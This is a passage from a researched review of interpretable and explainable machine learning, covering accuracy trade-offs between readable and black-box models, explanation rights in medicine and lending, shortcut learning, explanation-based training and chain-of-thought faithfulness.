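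In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply to London. They agree that post-hoc explanations have serious limits. If a method highlights the parts of a breast scan that led a model to call a patient high-risk, a doctor who disagrees with the model still has little reason to change her mind. But they defend interpretable models, because a patient benefits from a diagnosis only if a doctor uses it well. In one interview study, some pathologists wanted a model only to point out suspicious areas, and didn't think it had to be very accurate. Other doctors may refuse to use a system they can't understand.

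Suppose that doctors working alone get 80% of diagnoses right, a black box gets 90% right and an interpretable model gets 88% right. Doctors follow the black box half the time and the interpretable model nine times out of ten, regardless of whether the model is right. They will then get 85% of diagnoses right with the black box and about 87% with the interpretable model, even though the interpretable model is less accurate on its own.

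This is a good reason not to choose a model by its test score alone. It is a weaker objection to the trials London proposes, because a trial that measured patients' outcomes would include the effect of doctors refusing to use a black box. The invented numbers could also be changed to give the opposite result, if doctors followed a readable model when they shouldn't. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

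*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box, but argues that they can still help doctors understand how the system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions to others. Like the claim that doctors will use interpretable models more, this argument depends on what doctors do with the explanations.

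Validation is also limited by the cases available for testing. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares an unexplained model's predictions to those of an oracle. The oracle gives no reasons, so people can believe it only on outside evidence, such as its track record. That record is good evidence about similar cases, but it may no longer apply if a hospital buys a new scanner. Someone who knew what the model relied on might see the problem before patients came to harm. Validation can catch it too, but only after someone has collected new cases.

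### Explanations owed to the people affected

People may be entitled to an explanation whether or not it improves accuracy. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant because a credit bureau's records show that she went bankrupt last year. If that record is wrong, an explanation tells her what to dispute. Correcting it may make almost no difference to the model's average accuracy across all customers, but the explanation gives her a way to reverse a wrong decision.

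Several laws reflect this reasoning. American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. Saying that an applicant's score was too low isn't enough, and a lender can't avoid the requirement by showing that its model is accurate. The preamble to the European Union's data protection regulation mentions a right to have an automated decision explained and to challenge it, but the preamble isn't binding, and lawyers disagree about whether the regulation creates such a right. The EU's later AI Act does include a right to an explanation, for decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and seriously affect someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

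An explanation has to be faithful to serve this purpose. If the bank's letter cites the applicant's income when the supposed bankruptcy was decisive, she will dispute the wrong thing. If the letter is convincing, she might not dispute the decision at all.

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that a right to an explanation is the best remedy. They think that people harmed by an algorithm's decision usually want someone to act, and that outside auditors could do more by testing how a system responds to different inputs. For example, an auditor could discover that a bank rejects too many people from one district, which no applicant could learn from her own rejection letter. But an audit of thousands of decisions could easily miss a bankruptcy wrongly recorded in one person's file, which an explanation of that person's decision could reveal.

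Contesting a decision isn't entirely separate from prediction. To know whether the bankruptcy is worth disputing, the applicant needs some idea of what the model would output without it, which is a question of simulatability. If enough applicants dispute false bankruptcy records, the bank will learn that its data is unreliable and can correct it and refit the model. The explanations would then have improved predictive accuracy, although the applicants' right to them didn't depend on that improvement.

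### What experiments should find

If trust and prediction are separate goals, experiments should find that either can improve without the other. Some explanations should raise reported trust, or lead people to follow a model more often, without making their judgements more accurate. A fluent reason for a wrong diagnosis could easily do this. In other cases, accuracy should improve without a rise in trust. A doctor might make better diagnoses with a well-tested black box and still say in a questionnaire that she doesn't trust it. An explanation might also expose a weakness in the model, which would lower her trust but help her use the model better.

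Researchers have to measure both outcomes in the same study to detect this. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the model's predictions the same. It also recommends recording how often people catch the model's errors, whether they accept or reject its advice appropriately, and what they say about it.

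The view would be hard to defend if trust and accuracy rose and fell together across many tasks and kinds of explanation. A single study in which both rose would be weak evidence against it, because separate goals can sometimes have the same solution. With 200 apartment sales, for example, the true model also predicted best.

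## Does an interpretable model predict less accurately?

Breiman expected people to give up some accuracy for a model they could read, while Rudin thinks they usually don't have to. Researchers can test this by fitting interpretable and black-box models to the same data and comparing their errors on cases held back from training. Most of these comparisons use tables in which each row is a case, such as an apartment or a loan, and each column is a feature.

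According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Hand found in an early comparison that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular collection of datasets. The remaining loss may not be negligible. Suppose that always predicting the most common answer is wrong 30% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10%. A simple model that achieves 90% of this improvement is wrong 12% of the time. That is two more errors in every hundred cases, or 20% more than the complex model makes.

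### How an explainable boosting machine works

The readable method that does best on tables is usually the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It belongs to a family called generalised additive models, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes as sums of separate curves, one for each feature. The apartment pricing formula is a simple example in which every curve is a straight line. An EBM lets the lines bend and adds a few terms that depend on two features at once:

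price = baseline + *f*<sub>1</sub>(area) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(bathrooms) + *f*<sub>12</sub>(area, bathrooms).

The computer builds the curves gradually:

1. It starts with every curve flat, so that the output for every apartment is the average price.
2. It takes one feature and fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using only that feature. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve.
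3. It does the same for the next feature, and goes round all of them many times.
4. It then looks for the pairs of features that best predict the errors that remain, and fits a small grid of corrections for each pair it selects.

"Boosting" means repeatedly fitting small models to the remaining errors. Ordinary boosted trees work in much the same way as an EBM, but each tree can use many features, so nobody can separate the effect of floor area from the effects of the other features. In an EBM, the small trees for floor area add up to one curve that a person can view on a graph.

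Suppose the baseline is $500,000 and the curves add $60,000 for 700 square feet and $60,000 for two bathrooms. The pair term might subtract $15,000, because a second bathroom leaves less living space in a small apartment. The output is just the sum of these four numbers, $605,000. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model adds its terms the same way and converts the total into a probability.

An EBM can only approximate an effect that depends on three features, such as a second bathroom lowering the price only in small apartments on the ground floor. Models with three or more possible outcomes are also harder to read. Each outcome has its own set of curves, and a rising curve for one outcome doesn't mean its probability rises, because another outcome's curve may rise faster.

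### Comparisons on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This conclusion is fairly modest, because a strict trade-off would mean that a more interpretable model always predicts worse. A few exceptions are enough to refute that, and black boxes could still be more accurate on average.

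Billa, Orlandi and colleagues ran a much larger benchmark in January 2026, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They count sixteen methods, but four appear in both groups, so there are twelve. They scored numerical predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. They scored yes-or-no predictions by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

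EBMs came first on numerical outcomes, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula to fit the data. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. On yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight advantage, but the other methods' scores overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues could not reliably rank most of them. They also could not predict from a dataset's size, balance or complexity which method would do best.

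They also tested the methods on changed data. For numerical outcomes, they trained each model on three quarters of the range and tested it on the rest. For example, a model might learn from every apartment except the most expensive quarter, and then price those. EBMs, symbolic regression and a neural additive model called IGANN stayed at the top of the ranking. Decision trees and polynomial regression, which adds squares and products of the features to a linear model, fell. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and again found no clear order. These rankings only compare the readable methods with one another, so they don't show whether a black box would have predicted the changed data more accurately.

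Billa and colleagues conclude that modern interpretable methods can achieve "competitive" accuracy, but their benchmark includes no black-box models for comparison. Their results are good evidence about which interpretable method to try first, but very little evidence about how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing one over a black box.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026), a more recent comparison, does include black boxes. It tested a new hybrid model, TICL³, against many others on four collections of datasets. The table gives the average percentage of cases that five of the models classified correctly. CatBoost is a popular form of boosted trees. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network that takes a table of labelled cases as part of its input and predicts the labels of new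 cases without further training.

| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | TICL³ (hybrid) | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

On average across the collections, weighted by their number of datasets, the EBM was about 1.1 percentage points behind CatBoost and about 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. The gap was larger for numerical outcomes, where the EBM's average error on 119 datasets was about 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

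A developer who compared an EBM only with boosted trees could therefore reasonably say that it loses almost no accuracy, at least on classification tasks. That comparison made sense when boosted trees were the best models for tables, but black boxes have since improved. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that some newer neural networks, and foundation models on small datasets, match or outperform boosted trees.

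There are reasons not to treat the 3.5 points as settled. Eisenberg and colleagues limited every training set to 1,600 rows, which may suit a foundation model better than methods that learn only from the dataset they are given. They were also promoting a rival to the EBM, and Rudin complains that researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than the baselines, and to leave out datasets on which their method does badly. Billa and colleagues give what looks like an example. The researchers who introduced IGANN found that it could beat EBMs, but they had set the number of pair terms in the EBMs to zero. When Billa and colleagues allowed pairs, the EBMs often did better.

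### Where the 70% figure comes from

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that for almost 70% of the nearly 100 datasets tested, a more explainable model "could be used without sacrificing accuracy". The article summarises a paper in the *Journal of Big Data* by the same writers and Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp.

The paper gives a similar percentage for nearly the opposite result. The best black box had a higher F1 score than the best readable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%), and the readable model did as well or better on the other 28. The article may be counting small losses as no loss, since the gap was small on most of the datasets. But the article gives no threshold for a small loss, and the two percentages are so close that someone may simply have reversed the finding.

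The paper's readable models were decision trees, logistic regressions and rule lists with no more than seven parts, a limit the researchers took from psychological work on how much people can hold in mind. The black boxes included random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which can separate two classes with a curved boundary. The gap in accuracy was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and on a few others the readable model was far ahead.

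The gap tended to be larger when no straight line could separate the classes, and smaller when much of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second result fits Rudin's expectation that simple models do well on noisy problems. The researchers also narrowed the gap by training the small models on the black box's outputs instead of the true outcomes, which made them slightly more accurate on average. They suggest that the black box had filtered out some chance patterns in the data that the small models would otherwise have learned.

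The researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test cases, choosing from up to six black boxes but only three readable models, so some of the black boxes' 62 wins may be luck. But the paper didn't test boosted trees or foundation models, which might have won more often, or EBMs, which might have improved the readable models' results.

### Readable models with a black box inside

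Some researchers have tried to close the gap by using a neural network to build the readable model. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) starts with an ordinary neural network trained on tabular data. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first network's internal numbers into features, ideally with only a few active for each case. For each feature, another program searches for a short rule describing the cases that activate it most. The output is a weighted sum of the active features.

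On seven datasets, XNNTab's F1 score was 1.9 points lower on average than that of XGBoost, another form of boosted trees, but the difference varied widely. XNNTab was 0.2 points ahead when predicting which customers would leave a company, and 6.4 points behind on Covertype, a forestry dataset with 581,012 cases. XNNTab was also hardest to read on Covertype, where an average of 115 features were active in each decision. Its rules were short, but a person would have needed to combine more than a hundred of them to follow one output. For spam detection, about three features were active and the gap was 0.9 points.

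The choice of measure matters here too. On Covertype, XNNTab classified 96.8% of cases correctly, against 97.6% for the best neural network in the comparison, so it seems to have lost less than one percentage point. The F1 score that Elhadri and colleagues used gives every type of forest equal weight, however rare, while accuracy gives every case equal weight. A model that often misclassifies the rare types can therefore have a much lower F1 score but almost the same accuracy. The two comparisons also used different black boxes and divided the data differently, so the choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain why their results differ.

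The rules are approximate as well. For one feature used to predict income, the rule "unmarried, aged 37 or under, and below a certain level of education" covers only 61% of the training cases that strongly activate the feature. It doesn't explain why the feature was active in the other 39%. Elhadri and colleagues accept that the rules are post-hoc and that some features have none, so the meaning of the terms in the weighted sum is inexact even though the sum itself is exact.

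TICL³, the hybrid in the earlier table, came within 1.1 points of TabICLv2 on average and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons. It makes a prediction in three steps:

1. It fits one linear formula for the whole dataset to TabICLv2's outputs, much as the earlier researchers trained small models on a black box's outputs.
2. For each new case, it finds the 400 training cases that TabICLv2 represents most similarly, and fits a second linear formula to what the first one got wrong on them.
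3. It adds the two formulas together and uses the result for that case.

A buyer would see how much each feature added to the price of her apartment, and the model would actually calculate the price by adding those amounts. But the next apartment would have a different formula. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding corrections for each case raised that to 89.9%. Those corrections, which hold only for one case and its neighbours, account for nearly 14 points of the accuracy, and a buyer who had memorised the shared formula would not have them.

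The explanation also leaves out how the model selected its 400 cases. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a weight of zero may still have affected the output by influencing that selection. A small change to the apartment could change which neighbours the model selects, and so change the explanation considerably. Whether TICL³ counts as interpretable depends on whether a person must understand only the final sum or also where its numbers came from.

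### Images and text

A single pixel's value means little to a person, so an additive model of pixels would be unreadable even if it were accurate. One alternative is a concept-bottleneck model. To identify a bird, for example, a neural network scores a photograph for concepts that people have chosen, such as "yellow breast" or "hooked beak", and a simple model then predicts the species from those scores alone. A user can see which concepts led to the prediction and, if the network has scored the beak wrongly, correct that score and get a new prediction.

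The bottleneck can lose information. Suppose 10% of the photographs show one of two equally common species that match on every concept in the list. The second model can't tell them apart, so it will get half of these wrong, or 5% of all photographs, even if the network scores every concept perfectly. A developer can add a concept that separates the two species, but she has to know what it is and usually label examples of it.

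She can also let the network give each concept a fine-grained score instead of a yes or no. The network may then learn to encode other information in the decimals. For instance, it might score "yellow breast" as 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for the other. This restores the accuracy, but the score no longer reflects only whether the breast is yellow. A small accuracy gap between a concept-bottleneck model and a black box is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked what the scores contain. The gap also depends on the list of concepts, so a single figure for all image tasks would mean little.

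The same design works for some text. A network could score a restaurant review for complaints about the food or the service, and a simple model could predict the star rating from those scores. It is much harder to think of a list of concepts that would be enough for a model to write the review. INSEAD Knowledge recommends that companies try simple models first, but says a black box may be the only feasible option for applications such as facial recognition and ChatGPT.

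### What counts as readable

Researchers who disagree about the trade-off often mean different things by an interpretable model. Most benchmarks classify models by type, so any decision tree or additive model counts as interpretable. Billa and colleagues allowed trees up to six levels deep, which can end in as many as 64 outcomes. The paper behind the INSEAD article allowed seven parts and classed a tree with more than 50 parts as a black box. The same tree could therefore count as a success for interpretable models in one study and for black boxes in the other.

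Lipton's point about unwieldy lists of rules applies to additive models too, since nobody could keep 60 curves in mind. The gap in accuracy will usually look small if researchers count such models as interpretable, and larger if they limit interpretable models to seven parts. Researchers who disagree about the gap can therefore both be right about their own results.

Comparing models of the same type avoids some of this difficulty, because a tree with fewer branches is clearly easier to follow. Billa and colleagues made two such comparisons, with different results. Polynomial regression predicted numerical outcomes better than ordinary linear regression, but its formulas had many more terms, which looks like the trade-off Breiman expected. A program that searches for the best small tree produced trees that were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate. The main drawback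 was that the search took about a hundred times longer.

Size isn't a complete measure of interpretability either. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "character" score was too low. The rule is very short, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the score measures. They asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two datasets. They then kept the five best-understood of the ten most predictive features, and report that models using these remained accurate. They had not yet tested whether users understood the resulting explanations better.

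The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, notes that it is unclear what interpretability is, and thinks researchers should look more closely at the simple models that everyone assumes have it. The large benchmarks don't do this. Kruschel and colleagues themselves judged the models' graphs, and decision trees ranked low by their criteria. Billa and colleagues found that ranking counter-intuitive, but did not try to measure interpretability across different types of model because they knew of no accepted way to do it.

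A developer with one dataset can avoid much of this argument by comparing models on it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, then trying an additive model, then something more complex, and measuring the gain at each step. If her data resembles Covertype, she will find a large gap between the simple and complex models that the averages would have hidden. If the gap is half a point, she can decide whether that gain justifies using a model she can't interpret.

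## Can explanations be used to make a model more accurate?

A developer who picks a black box for its accuracy may still be able to use explanations to improve it, either by repairing the model or by training a better one. A post-hoc explanation can't improve accuracy by itself, because it describes a trained model without changing its outputs. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is a special case, because that reasoning can change the answer.

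The size of any gain depends on the cases used to measure it. A repaired model may do much better on cases from a new hospital but slightly worse on test cases from the old one.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

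Another method in the project learned readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

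The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct a network for asthma but couldn't tell what else might need correcting, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors fitted an additive model, from the same family as the explainable boosting machine, to the project's records of 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for a boosting method. One of its graphs showed the asthma effect. Others showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. A developer can easily correct such effects in an additive model, for example by deleting or redrawing the term for asthma, without changing the other terms.

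### Why the test data hid the fault

The patients held back for testing had received the same care as those used for training. The test patients with asthma therefore also died less often, so a model that rated them low-risk was accurate.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die if they go to intensive care, and 20% would die if a hospital sent them home. The table compares two models by the average squared difference between the risk they give and what happens (1 for a death, 0 for survival):

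| Risk the model gives asthmatic patients | Error on test patients, who had intensive care | Error on patients sent home |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.0700 | 0.1600 |

The first model scores better on the test data, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the second. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only increase confidence in the wrong choice, and a developer who repaired the first model would see its measured accuracy fall.

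Whether a model should keep the asthma effect depends on its purpose. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that wants to know how many of its customers will die under the care they actually get, and so should keep the effect. Caruana also warns that removing the asthma column doesn't solve the problem, because other columns, such as wheezing, could then carry part of the same pattern, and it would be harder to spot.

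The pneumonia case is strong evidence that a readable model can reveal a dangerous fault, but it doesn't measure how much repairing the fault helps. Caruana and his co-authors give no accuracy figure for a repaired model, and they could hardly have calculated a useful one from their records, because the asthmatic patients had usually received intensive care.

In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues later edited the same model with a physician, using a tool that lets people redraw its graphs. They removed the asthma effect, so patients with asthma were given an average risk. They also found that the predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, perhaps because there were so few of them, and raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. This second edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. Physicians wanted the change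 because they feared the original pattern would deprive very old people of care they needed.

People can disagree about whether a pattern is a fault. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model of loan repayment that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Two raised those scores, while another wouldn't do so without consulting finance experts. One participant recalled that smoothing out small bumps had made models at work more accurate in use, but this was not tested.

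### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Doctors could question the asthma rule because it was written in words they understood, but a fault in an image model may not have a name. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising marks that differed between hospitals, some of which had more pneumonia patients than others. Such a feature, called a shortcut, goes with the right answer in the data but has no real connection to it, like the highway in the background of car photographs. Testing the network on cases from the same hospitals doesn't reveal the shortcut.

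Post-hoc explanations have exposed some shortcuts, such as one model's use of a copyright tag in the corner of photographs to recognise horses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who didn't already suspect it. They planted shortcuts in training images, for instance by pasting a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays made it choose the pre-puberty class more than 85% of the time. They also trained sound models that ignored the tag, and compared their explanations with those of the faulty models.

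When an X-ray contained the tag, attributions usually highlighted it for the faulty model, but they often highlighted it for the sound model too. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily suspect the sound model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the faulty model's attribution maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against a map that marked only the tag, and the sound model's scored between 0.46 and 0.61.

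On X-rays without the tag, the explanations gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Most of the attribution methods did produce different maps for the two models on these images, but a developer normally has only one model and no sound version to compare it with. The methods also did poorly at revealing a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Such a blur is harder to see than a tag.

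Adebayo and his co-authors then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the median ratings for a model that relied on a shortcut:

| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 |
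| Feature attributions | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is neutral, and only warned participants who saw the importance of concepts rejected the model. That method measures how much an output depends on a concept defined in advance, so it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to define. Unwarned participants who saw influential training images gave both the faulty model and the sound one a 3, so doubt wasn't always a response to the fault.

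*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more favorable view. It argues that some explanations may be effective at finding unknown shortcuts, and therefore proposes a different way to score explanations. At present, though, the safest use of a post-hoc explanation is to check a particular suspicion. A developer who thinks a model may rely on hospital tags can look at explanations for X-rays that have them, then add and remove the tags and see whether the outputs change.

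### Training a model with explanations

Once someone has identified a shortcut, they can train a new model not to use it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty to the loss that the computer reduces during training. Their loss is

*L* = −Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> *y<sub>nk</sub>* log *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* + *λ*<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> (*A<sub>nd</sub>* · ∂/∂*x<sub>nd</sub>* Σ<sub>k</sub> log *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>*)² + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *θ<sub>i</sub>*².

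It has three terms:

- **Right answers.** *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the probability the model gives to class *k* for case *n*, and *y<sub>nk</sub>* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A case costs 0.11 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if it gives it 50%.
- **Right reasons.** *A<sub>nd</sub>* is 1 if a person has marked feature *d* as irrelevant in case *n*, and 0 otherwise. The derivative is a simple feature attribution. It measures how much the log probabilities, added up over the classes, would change if the feature changed slightly. The penalty is therefore large if a marked feature has a strong effect, and unmarked features cost nothing.
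- **Small weights.** The *θ<sub>i</sub>* are the model's fitted numbers. Keeping them small is a standard way to stop a model from fitting accidents in the training data.

The developer chooses *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> to weight the last two terms. Ross and his co-authors mostly used 1,000 for *λ*<sub>1</sub>. If the derivative for one marked pixel is 0.02, the penalty is 1,000 × 0.02², or 0.4, about the same as the loss from giving the correct answer a probability of only 67%. The model can usually reduce its loss by learning another way to predict the answer.

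They tested this on images of handwritten digits. Their network classified 96% of the ordinary test images correctly. They then added a small grey square to a corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images, so the network could identify the digit from the square, but the shade was random in the test images.

| Training and test images | Penalty on the square | Test accuracy |
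|---|---|---|
| No squares | No | 96% |
| Squares, with random shades in the test | No | 55% |
| Squares, with random shades in the test | Yes | About 96% |

The penalty recovered all the lost accuracy, but it didn't make the network better than one trained on clean images. Without the penalty, the network trained on squares classified 99.6% of its training images correctly, compared with 98% for the network trained on clean images. Anyone who tested it only on images with the same squares would have thought the shortcut was an improvement.

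In a simpler experiment, a penalty did help on ordinary data. Ross and his co-authors made tiny coloured images that a network could classify by checking whether the four corners matched. When they marked all the pixels except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of almost 10,000. The improvement came from the researchers' knowledge of which pixels mattered, and the explanation was a way to get that knowledge into the model.

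They also tried a method for cases where nobody knows which features are irrelevant. They trained one network, marked the features it relied on most, trained a second network with a penalty on those features, and so on. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that work differently, much as Rudin wants users to choose from a Rashomon set. In the grey-square experiment, the second network already recovered the 96%.

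### Weaker gains in newer tests

The squares were easy to target because they were small, separate from the digit and marked exactly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested harder shortcuts. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and made one of three things depend on the type of clothing: a coloured square, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then compared ways of using a mask that marked the clothing.

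Two of these methods constrain the model's attributions, as Ross's penalty does. Averaged over settings, they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points when the shortcut no longer matched the clothing. But they raised a measure of how well the attributions agreed with the mask by up to 14 points, so a developer who checked only the attributions would have thought the model had improved much more than it had.

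Another method trained the model on extra copies of the images with the background removed, which raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It needs a person to mark the clothing but doesn't use any explanation of the model. It worked best on squares and strong background shortcuts, which the mask could remove, and less well on the tint, which also covered the clothing.

None of the methods helped noticeably when the training data had no shortcut. When the data did have a shortcut, the gains often came with lower accuracy on test images that also contained it. Even these modest gains may be overstated, because Dembinsky and his co-authors chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same test images they used to report the result, which a developer preparing a model for an unknown hospital can't do.

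Delzer and Bender, however, found that correction methods based on explanations generally beat those that weren't, in a comparison on images with little training data and very strong shortcuts. The most consistent method uses counterfactual explanations. A program changes an image just enough to change the model's output, and the altered image goes into the training data. For example, if adding a hospital mark to a healthy patient's X-ray changes the output to "pneumonia", training on that X-ray with the label "healthy" makes the model less likely to use the mark.

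This may not conflict with the weaker results for penalties. Delzer and Bender didn't test Ross's penalty, and the best method in each comparison changed the training data instead of directly constraining attributions. All their other methods needed labels showing which images contained the shortcut. People rarely have time to write these labels, and the automatic tool Delzer and Bender tried worked poorly when few images lacked the shortcut. Having so few of these images also made it hard to tune the methods reliably.

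Explanations of one model can also help train another. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attributions from a trained translation model to a smaller one. Some kinds of attribution clearly improved the smaller model's translations. However, the researchers had computed the attributions using the finished translation, which a real user would not have yet, so the attributions carried clues about the words the smaller model had to produce. The researchers therefore use the smaller model's scores to compare attribution methods, and don't present them as ordinary test accuracy.

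### Writing out steps before answering

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In chain-of-thought prompting, people show the model a few questions with worked answers, and it writes out steps before answering a new question. Mucsányi and colleagues note that a model that often gets an answer wrong without steps may get it right with them, and suggest that the model "learns to rely on the right cues".

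A simpler reason for the improvement is that writing out the steps gives a language model more passes and somewhere to keep its intermediate results. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers of calculation for each token. If it is asked for 37 × 48 with no working, it has to get the first digit of the answer from a single pass through those layers. If it first writes that 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296, it only has to add two numbers it has already written.

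Extra steps can also make a model less accurate. If a model gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its final answer will be right about 82% of the time. That is a large improvement for a model that would otherwise be right 40% of the time, but it makes a model that would otherwise be right 95% of the time worse.

A rise in accuracy therefore shows that the additional calculation helped, but not that the text gives the real reason for the answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman separated the two by replacing the steps with dots, which explain nothing. They trained models that could solve two difficult puzzles after writing a row of dots, but not if they had to answer at once. The models needed special training to do this, so the result may not apply to ordinary language models.

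In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models to find paths through mazes by first writing out the steps of a search program, which improved accuracy. But the models sometimes reached a correct path after writing invalid steps. When the researchers trained models on steps unrelated to the maze being solved, accuracy stayed about the same, and it rose on some unfamiliar mazes.

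These models were trained to solve puzzles, and the written steps probably matter more in the multiplication. If someone changed 1,480 to 1,840 and the model then answered 2,136, it must have used the altered number. But steps that affect the answer may still omit something else that affects it. Suppose a prompt asks a language model to value an apartment and mentions the seller's asking price. The model might write out a calculation based on floor area and bathrooms, and get a better estimate because it did the arithmetic properly, but choose a rate per square foot that brings the result close to the asking price. A buyer who read the calculation would not expect a higher asking price to raise the estimate.

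## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

An explanation that leaves a model's accuracy unchanged may still help people predict its outputs. A doctor who can predict which patients a model will be wrong about knows when to order another test. In experiments, people have predicted a model's outputs better when they could see a short formula for the model. Explanations of single outputs have helped in a few tasks and made no detectable difference in many others.

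### Testing people without giving away the answer

Most of these experiments adapt Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation tests. In forward simulation, participants study cases with the model's outputs, then predict its outputs for new cases. In counterfactual simulation, they usually predict the output for an edited version of a case they have seen. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants make the edit themselves, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. The simulatability gain is how much explanations improve these predictions.

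If people see an explanation for the same case they have to predict, they can work out the answer from the explanation without learning anything about the model. For example, if a feature attribution for a loan application has three long bars pointing towards "reject" and one short bar pointing towards "accept", they can tell that the model will reject the loan. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs, such as its grade for a wine. Everyone who saw attributions added up the bars, at least roughly, though one just counted which colour there was more of.

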